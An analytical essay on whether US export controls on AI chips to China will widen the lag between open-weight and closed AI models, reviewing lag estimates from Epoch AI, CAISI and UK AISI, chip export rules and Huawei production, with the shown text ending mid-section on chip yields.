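# Will China's Shortage of AI Chips Widen the Gap Between Open and Closed Models?

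## The question and the terms it uses

Most of the strongest AI models that anyone can download now come from Chinese companies. These companies have far less computing power than the American laboratories, which mostly keep their best models behind a paid service, and the United States limits the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If these limits slow Chinese developers, downloadable models may fall further behind. A Western developer that waits some months before publishing its own model would then again gain significant time during which nobody could download anything comparable. Waiting gains little if Chinese developers keep pace anyway. The two questions are therefore whether scarce chips will widen the gap between open and closed models, and whether a wider gap would make delaying publication useful again.

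### Weights, and why publication is final

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model has learned and determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion of them, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or approved partners. The term "open source" is used more loosely. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, notes that most of the models it describes as open are only open-weight, because their developers have not released the training data.

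Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. A cloud company can run that many chips and sell access to the model, but a hobbyist or a small hospital cannot.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses these controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can roll back the existing copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates. Developers train open models to refuse dangerous requests, but skilled users can remove this training, so it mostly deters casual misuse. The same report says open weights also have real benefits, such as allowing outside researchers to study a model and find its flaws. But a developer who misjudges the balance between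 these risks and benefits cannot undo the release.

### What a delay is meant to achieve

Delayed open release is a compromise: the developer publishes the weights, but after a waiting period, usually once stronger closed models exist. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, whose largest version became downloadable 264 days after the announcement. It took a related course in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open language model in half a decade. OpenAI approved that release partly because the model sat behind the closed frontier, including GPT-5, which followed two days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). (The article's author objects to the whole practice and fears that it will leave the best models permanently behind paywalls.)

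The waiting period is meant to give defenders a head start. Selected security teams and software maintainers get the AI model early so they can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models such a release, the defenders' advantage drops to zero when the AI model becomes public.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when a window of this kind succeeds. Defenders must finish deploying their protection before the scheduled publication, and also before adversaries obtain an adequate substitute by some other route. If defenders deploy at an average rate μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ per year, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

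μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then works with a probability of about 11%, and an endless one would hardly do better, since the formula's maximum with these values is one in nine. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the formula's structure still shows why a rival matters so much. If a rival publishes comparable weights, everyone has a substitute that same day, and the window closes regardless of the date the cautious developer had planned.

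Moonshot has come close to doing this twice in 2026. It offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. It did the same with K3.1 Pro on 23 October and 4 November. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company's tests of its own model deserve some caution, and a general score is an imperfect measure here because a substitute has to match the particular ability that worries the cautious developer. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, and Metro Libre reports that the published version solves 81% of a set of hard security problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. A Western developer holding back an exceptional hacking model might therefore still have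 some lead after K3.1 Pro, but one holding back a good coding assistant would have almost none.

### What the chips do, and what the controls restrict

AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are very good at the matrix arithmetic that neural networks consist of. In training, thousands of them run in parallel for long periods and adjust the model's weights step by step. The amount of work is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Luong lists 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 listed for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both models were released in 2025. Most of an AI laboratory's compute spending goes to experiments rather than final training runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. A chip shortage therefore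 also reduces the number of ideas a laboratory can try.

A model also needs chips each time someone uses it. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* in Scientific American. Moonshot still published the weights the following week. The shortage may even have made publication more attractive, since other companies could then run the model on their own chips.

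US export controls have restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and they also cover the equipment used to make them. Companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they buy them abroad, although since January 2026 US officials have reviewed some sales of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Because the controls restrict hardware, they affect future models but, as Commey observes, cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

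### The developers

Five Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and persuaded many people that a Chinese laboratory could approach the frontier (the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date) on a modest budget. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. The US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. MiniMax is a smaller company listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, is much larger than the other four, and its Qwen family is the most widely used. Rai (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months.

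The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Their strongest models are closed. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag has averaged about four months on general benchmarks since January 2026 and is six to seven months in cybersecurity.

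### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting chip limits to restore the value of delay runs as follows.

1. Export controls keep the compute of Chinese developers well below that of American ones.
2. Less compute means a longer lag.
3. Efficiency gains, imitation and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) do not make up the difference.
4. The best open weights continue to come from the developers that the controls constrain.
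5. A longer lag gives defenders time that they can use.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. The premises are surely not independent, but an argument with several plausible steps can still be much less likely to hold than any one of them.

Premise 1 makes claims about the size of a gap and its cause. The size is not much disputed. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap would narrow if China bought, made, smuggled or rented enough chips, or if Washington lifted the rules. The cause is less clear. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, while China's major cloud providers made less than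 $40 billion, though another estimate put the Chinese total at $98 billion. Because budgets are so unequal, some gap in chips would probably remain under free trade. The controls may themselves explain part of the difference in spending, since Chinese companies cannot spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell them. To the extent that the difference has other causes, changing the rules will affect the gap less than either side of the debate expects.

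Premise 2 fails if capability stops depending so heavily on compute. Luong leans toward this view, arguing that ever larger training runs bring diminishing returns. The premise is also ambiguous about whether having less compute produces a steady lag or a growing one. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute may trail by the same number of months while both grow at the same rate. For the lag to *lengthen*, the ratio has to widen, or the same ratio has to produce a longer lag than it used to. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much so far, and that this is why the capability gap has not either. That fits premise 2 but hardly tests it, because a test would require a period in which the ratio clearly grew.

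Premise 3 is about whether followers can close the compute gap with better methods. A method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap at tenfold, so only methods that help followers more than the leader can close it. Distillation is the best candidate, and Epoch AI guesses that it reduces a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it completely. The premise would be false if such methods together made up for the whole compute ratio, but a smaller gain could still defeat the conclusion. If the ratio rose from ten to twenty, followers would only need to double their relative efficiency once more to avoid falling further behind.

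Premise 4 can fail in two ways, with opposite results. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, the open–closed lag grows even if chips are not the cause. If a developer with plentiful chips publishes near the frontier, the lag shrinks and the controls become irrelevant. The second possibility is plausible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

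Premise 5 is that the extra months make people safer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers a hopeful case in which the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals people want them to. If those models were about six months ahead, they would have six months to warn people of dangerous open ones, prepare and work out a strategy. The premise is false if defenders cannot act in the time available, or if the attackers who matter don't wait for open weights because they steal a model, distil it or buy access through a middleman. In that second case, withholding weights may delay defenders more than attackers. Another worry is how quickly attackers can use open models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks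 on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Extra months of lag help against such attacks only if they lead to the fixes being installed on people's machines.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this subject mix up three gaps. The China–US gap is the difference between the best Chinese and American models, whether open or closed. The open–closed gap is the difference between the best downloadable model and the best closed one, regardless of where they were made. The compute-poor–compute-rich gap is the difference between developers with few chips and those with many. Chip controls affect the compute gap directly and the China–US gap through it. Delayed release depends only on the open–closed gap.

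The categories of Chinese, open and compute-poor developers currently overlap so heavily that one can easily be mistaken for another. Epoch AI asks whether "compute-poor" should mean Chinese laboratories or the makers of open models, and finds that the answer could change as chips move and as companies change their minds about openness. The French company Mistral is already an exception to the overlap, because it publishes open weights and has much less compute than OpenAI but is not subject to American controls on China. Meta is another exception. It was long the leading American publisher of open weights, though in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first fully closed model, according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026).

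Alibaba is the clearest case. It has kept its trillion-parameter model proprietary since September 2025, according to Digital Today, and in 2026 it made more of its top models proprietary. Its Qwen3.7-Max became the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba did not release the weights, while two less capable models from the preceding Qwen3.6 series stayed free to download. Qwen3.7-Max brought China closer to the American frontier than it would otherwise have been, but it did not improve the models people could download. In July 2026 Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of its next flagship, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported. A decision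 like that can narrow the gap between open and closed models without any change in the number of chips in China.

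## How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates published in 2026 put open models about two to ten months behind closed ones. The estimates differ partly because they use different models and tests, and partly because they use different methods to convert test scores into months.

### Starting and stopping a clock

The simplest way to measure the lag needs only a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. An analyst marks thresholds on the scale, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it was the first model to cross certain thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

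Those 4.3 months could be assigned to either date. Assigned to September 2024, they are a forward-looking lag, the time open models will need to match the best closed models of that date. The backward-looking lag, assigned to January 2025, is the age of the closed frontier that the best open model has just matched. Forecasters and developers planning to delay publication need the forward-looking lag, but it can't be known yet for the newest closed models because open models haven't caught up with them. Averaging only the completed lags by starting date would include only quick catch-ups in the most recent months, so the lag would always seem to be shrinking. Researchers therefore report the backward-looking lag.

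When an open model crosses several score thresholds at once, its measured lag can differ for each, because closed models first crossed them at different times. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Kimi K2.5 crossed one threshold in January 2026, about ten months after a closed model first did, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, since no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a strong open model comes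 out, so a figure from release day is near the lowest point, and an average over all days is higher.

### Epoch AI's averages

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to compare the best open and closed models at each date since January 2023. Open models took an average of 3.5 months to match the best closed score, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. They trailed by an average of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

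In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of the year, with a somewhat different method. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Open models were on average four months and 8 points behind.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent. The closed frontier has risen by an average of 14 to 15 points a year, so 8 points should correspond to six and a half or seven months, and four months should correspond to only about 5 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defines "not significantly better". Because ECI scores contain error, Epoch randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recomputes every score each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. This generous rule shortens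 the lag in months but doesn't affect the gap in points, which is the difference between best estimates. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the lag would be six months, or 7 to 7.5 points at the average pace. Uneven progress probably accounts for the rest.

Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. Going by these best estimates, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the two models' margins of error overlap almost entirely, and under the 5% rule Kimi may well count as level with Gemini or a newer model.

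It is unclear whether the lag grew between the two studies. Four months is well within the October interval, and the two editions of the index use slightly different scales because each recalculates old scores. For example, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were four to six points apart in the October edition but less than three apart in the May one. Epoch AI calls the newer gap "slightly larger", and the data hardly support a stronger claim.

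Narrower tests have shown longer lags. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported on a furniture-assembly benchmark in which models reason about 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. The best open model on it, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Open models can therefore trail by four months overall but by considerably longer in the ability that worries a cautious developer.

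### Public and private benchmarks

The threshold method gives about 110 completed measurements of the lag across 17 benchmarks with good results for both kinds of model. The open models of 2026 trail by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly cannot see. Both lags were smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. Counting only Chinese open models leaves the results almost unchanged after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1.

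Open models lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones, most likely because public questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to tests they can inspect. American labs can do this too, so the longer private lag suggests that the makers of open models do it more. Subject matter may also explain some of the difference, since the lag was largest in reasoning and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. More speculatively, if the tuning explanation is right, the lag on real work could be longer than any benchmark shows, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

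The private figure may also be too high. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers try more of them. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a subtly faulty installation can lower the models' scores. Several of the private benchmarks were also not entirely private, which would raise closed models' scores. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC puzzles passed through closed developers' own services during testing.

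Few benchmarks cover every important model, so someone has to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made most of these judgements. People checked them and overruled some, always to include a datapoint. Some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the models' own developers. The exact number of months is therefore doubtful, but the trend is more credible because it appears in both sets, which have no benchmark in common.

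Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a similar low point with a different measure. It put the lead of closed models at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August and close to zero in February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The lead has since risen to 3.3 points, which Mozilla attributes to closed models built for reasoning. The timing is equally consistent with Mozilla's explanation and with the export controls of 2022 taking more than two years to have an effect.

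The view that open models were closest in January 2025 also faces a serious objection. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so using a single set for all models is a mistake. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 could have come close to closed models on the tests of its day and still have been further behind them in practical use than newer open models are behind today's closed ones.

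Mozilla's September edition supports the more optimistic reading. It used measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the result as a lag of about 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. No other series here shows them catching up so quickly, and Mozilla campaigns for open models, so the doubling rates are more doubtful than the 4.4-month lag.

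### What the government institutes measured

The clearest contrast between a developer's scores and independent ones comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro shortly after its release in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

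CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

Fitting this formula to all the results gives every model a single ability score, even models that didn't take every test. CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed in about 93% of attempts at a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

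Nearly all of this difference came from a few tests. The two models scored within three points of each other on three sets of competition mathematics, where both were close to full marks. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. It also ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers and reproduced one of the company's published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the gap. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, so it would be useful for someone else to run the same tests.

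CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the model, released on 16 June, level with GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. Some of the fall in the lag from eight months to six may reflect a change in CAISI's tests rather than progress by open models, because the tests for GLM-5.2 did not include the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which DeepSeek's model had done badly.

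The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured the gap in hacking ability using 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated attacks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

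DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the British short tasks. Its measured lag was therefore two, five or eight months, depending on who chose the tests and what they covered.

The trend in cybersecurity is the opposite of the trend in the 17 benchmarks, perhaps because hacking depends heavily on coding, where open models have done well. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. The institute's estimate that GLM-5.2 trails by four months does not reflect those jumps, because it compares GLM-5.2 with a model from February. The institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

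### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Kimi K3 received its first independent rankings in July 2026. Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, placed it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's general text ranking, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it was about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and below Fable 5 and Sol, and it came tenth on the Vals Index, which measures practical work by AI agents. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports both results in its summary of a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-5.5 in April to the day K3's weights came out. That is a short lag, but still far from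 the equality that the coding ranking suggested.

The gap was wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. The two institutes did not give the lag in months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was uncertain because it relied on a single benchmark.

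A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more training. Z.ai says the score on those Chrome vulnerabilities rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The government testers also got 24% for the older model, which makes the new score more believable. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview. Independent testers have confirmed the general picture. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier, and they quote CAISI's judgement that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but they had little to gain from exaggerating how quickly a rival had caught up with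 their company's model, unless they wanted tighter rules for open weights. Their five-month gap is reasonably close to Barry's six to seven months.

Alibaba said in July that a preview of its next Qwen model was second only to Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Nobody could download the model yet. Independent testing put DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models further behind than their developers had claimed, so it is sensible to add a few months to the lag that a developer's own claim implies.

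Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of the newest open models. Raschka gives it 337 points on the Progress Index, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, is the best American open model. It has 323 points and was 175 days behind at release. Without the Chinese models, the lag on this index would therefore be about six months instead of three.

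These figures all describe models running in large data centres. Tom's Hardware notes that in Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it. A lag of three months for a cloud company can be much longer for someone who has to run the model on a few machines.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

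In most of these studies the clock starts when customers can use a closed model, but its developer has had it for longer. Suppose a closed developer first reaches some level of ability at time c and releases the model at time r, and an open model of the same level appears at time o. The published lag is o − r. The distance to the true frontier is

o − c = (o − r) + (r − c).

A company cannot release a model before it exists, so r − c is never negative. The published lag is therefore a lower bound, apart from measurement error.

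Measuring from a closed model's release can leave out a large part of the lag. In the data behind its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI dates the publication of o3 to 20 December 2024 and the release of the version it tested to 16 April 2025. Measuring from the earlier date would add 117 days to any lag against o3, almost as much as the whole average lag of 2026. Some of those days may not count, because OpenAI may have improved the model in between. The same database lists an AI mathematician from Google DeepMind as unreleased and has no ECI score for it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected defenders.

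The trend has the same weakness. If American laboratories hold their models back for longer, for safety tests or commercial reasons, r − c grows and the published lag shrinks without any progress by open-model developers. If competition pushes laboratories to release sooner, the published lag grows without anyone slowing down. Outsiders cannot correct for this because developers rarely say when a model first reached a particular score. The published lag is still what matters for defenders who can buy only what is on sale. Defenders who get early access, as with Mythos Preview, have more time than the published lag suggests.

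### The measurements side by side

The lags below, in months, are based on different tests and different definitions of catching up, so a change within one series is more informative than a difference between two rows.

| Measure | Date | Lag | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: ECI, average since January 2023 | October 2025 | About 3 months | Large swings; no gap in summer 2024 |
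| Epoch AI: ECI, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months; 6 by the strict rule | Slightly longer |
| Nine public benchmarks, threshold method | 2026 | 4–6 months | Longer since January 2025 |
| Eight private benchmarks, threshold method | 2026 | 8–10 months | Longer since January 2025 |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | May 2026 | About 8 months | Typical of the US lead, by CAISI's trend lines |
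| CAISI: GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | About 6 months | Shorter, but with different tests |
| UK AISI: hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Shorter; 6–10 months in 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware: Mozilla's fit to METR task lengths | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Shrinking, by Mozilla's fit |
| Epoch AI: furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | No earlier figure |
| Barry: hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months | No earlier figure |
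| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | November 2026 | 64 days at release; 93 on 3 December | Shorter than Kimi K3's 95 days at release |

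## Chips China can buy or make

The argument's first premise is that export controls leave Chinese developers with much less compute than American ones. Chinese companies can legally add to their own stock of chips either by importing chips that the US and Chinese governments both permit or by buying from Huawei and other domestic makers. In 2026 official imports fell sharply, and the US government was only partly responsible. Domestic production grew fast, but from a low base.

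### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as the A100, a 2020 chip from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. The ban also covered Nvidia's new H100, which leading laboratories were about to buy in large numbers. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower connections to neighbouring chips put them just inside the limits. In October 2023 a second rule shut out both chips by judging processing power instead of connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does arithmetic slowly but moves data to and from its memory quickly, making it poor for training large models but quite useful for running them.

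In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too, and sales stopped. The administration reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales had to resume so that China would restart its shipments of rare earths, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Beijing then kept Chinese companies from buying many H20s.

On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would also allow the H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calculates that this chip has over six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the maximum that the ordinary limits permit. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and opposed the decision. Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, stayed off limits.

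The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Under the conditions listed by Financial Express, sales must not reduce the supply available to American customers, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and buyers must follow screening procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, so they pass through American customs on the way from the factory and incur a 25% tariff.

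### Why permission did not become supply

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing must also approve the imports. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. CNA also cites a July report that approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted companies to keep the H200s for training and run their models on Chinese chips.

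Those numbers are far smaller than those debated a year earlier. McGuire had considered a scenario in which Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, which would have given China more compute that year than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Fewer than 200,000 chips would be under 7% of the three million.

Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips was strong. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export limits, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Imports could recover somewhat even without H200s if Nvidia delivers those cards and Beijing lets them in.

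Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October for its licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200. It did not say how much of this came from H200s. If all of it did, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them, assuming a price of $30,000 each. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion, so most of them cannot be included in that quarter's sales.

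On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping AI chips to China and had left them out of its sales guidance. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for selling to China, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier. The day before Kress spoke, Washington had moved to restrict sales to foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

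Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days after the earnings call, but the rules did not change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get and that he did not expect that to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

China is short of AI chips, but Beijing has blocked or held up Nvidia chips it could buy. Industrial policy now looks like a simpler explanation than bargaining for better chips, because Huawei and its Chinese competitors need customers, and every large order for Nvidia chips takes some away. When Beijing blocked the H20, McGuire thought it was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better. Washington then offered something much better, and nearly a year later Beijing was still holding most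 of it at the border. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips.

The shortage of 2026 is therefore caused both by export controls and by Beijing holding back the H200 chips in Hong Kong. Which government is responsible hardly affects the near-term lag between models, but it matters a good deal for a forecast, because Beijing could release those chips almost at once. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stockpile would provide roughly two-thirds as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

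### How Huawei makes a weaker chip

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The best of the current generation, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on paper. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic per second as a dollar spent on the 950DT, and the same memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor).

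SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, prints the circuits. American and allied rules keep it from buying the best lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, so it must form the finest patterns through repeated exposures. This is slower and costs more. SMIC's leading process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the process the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Both companies are improving, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage until 2030.

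Defects are a further problem, especially for large chips. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of working pieces of silicon with area A is roughly

Y = e^(−DA).

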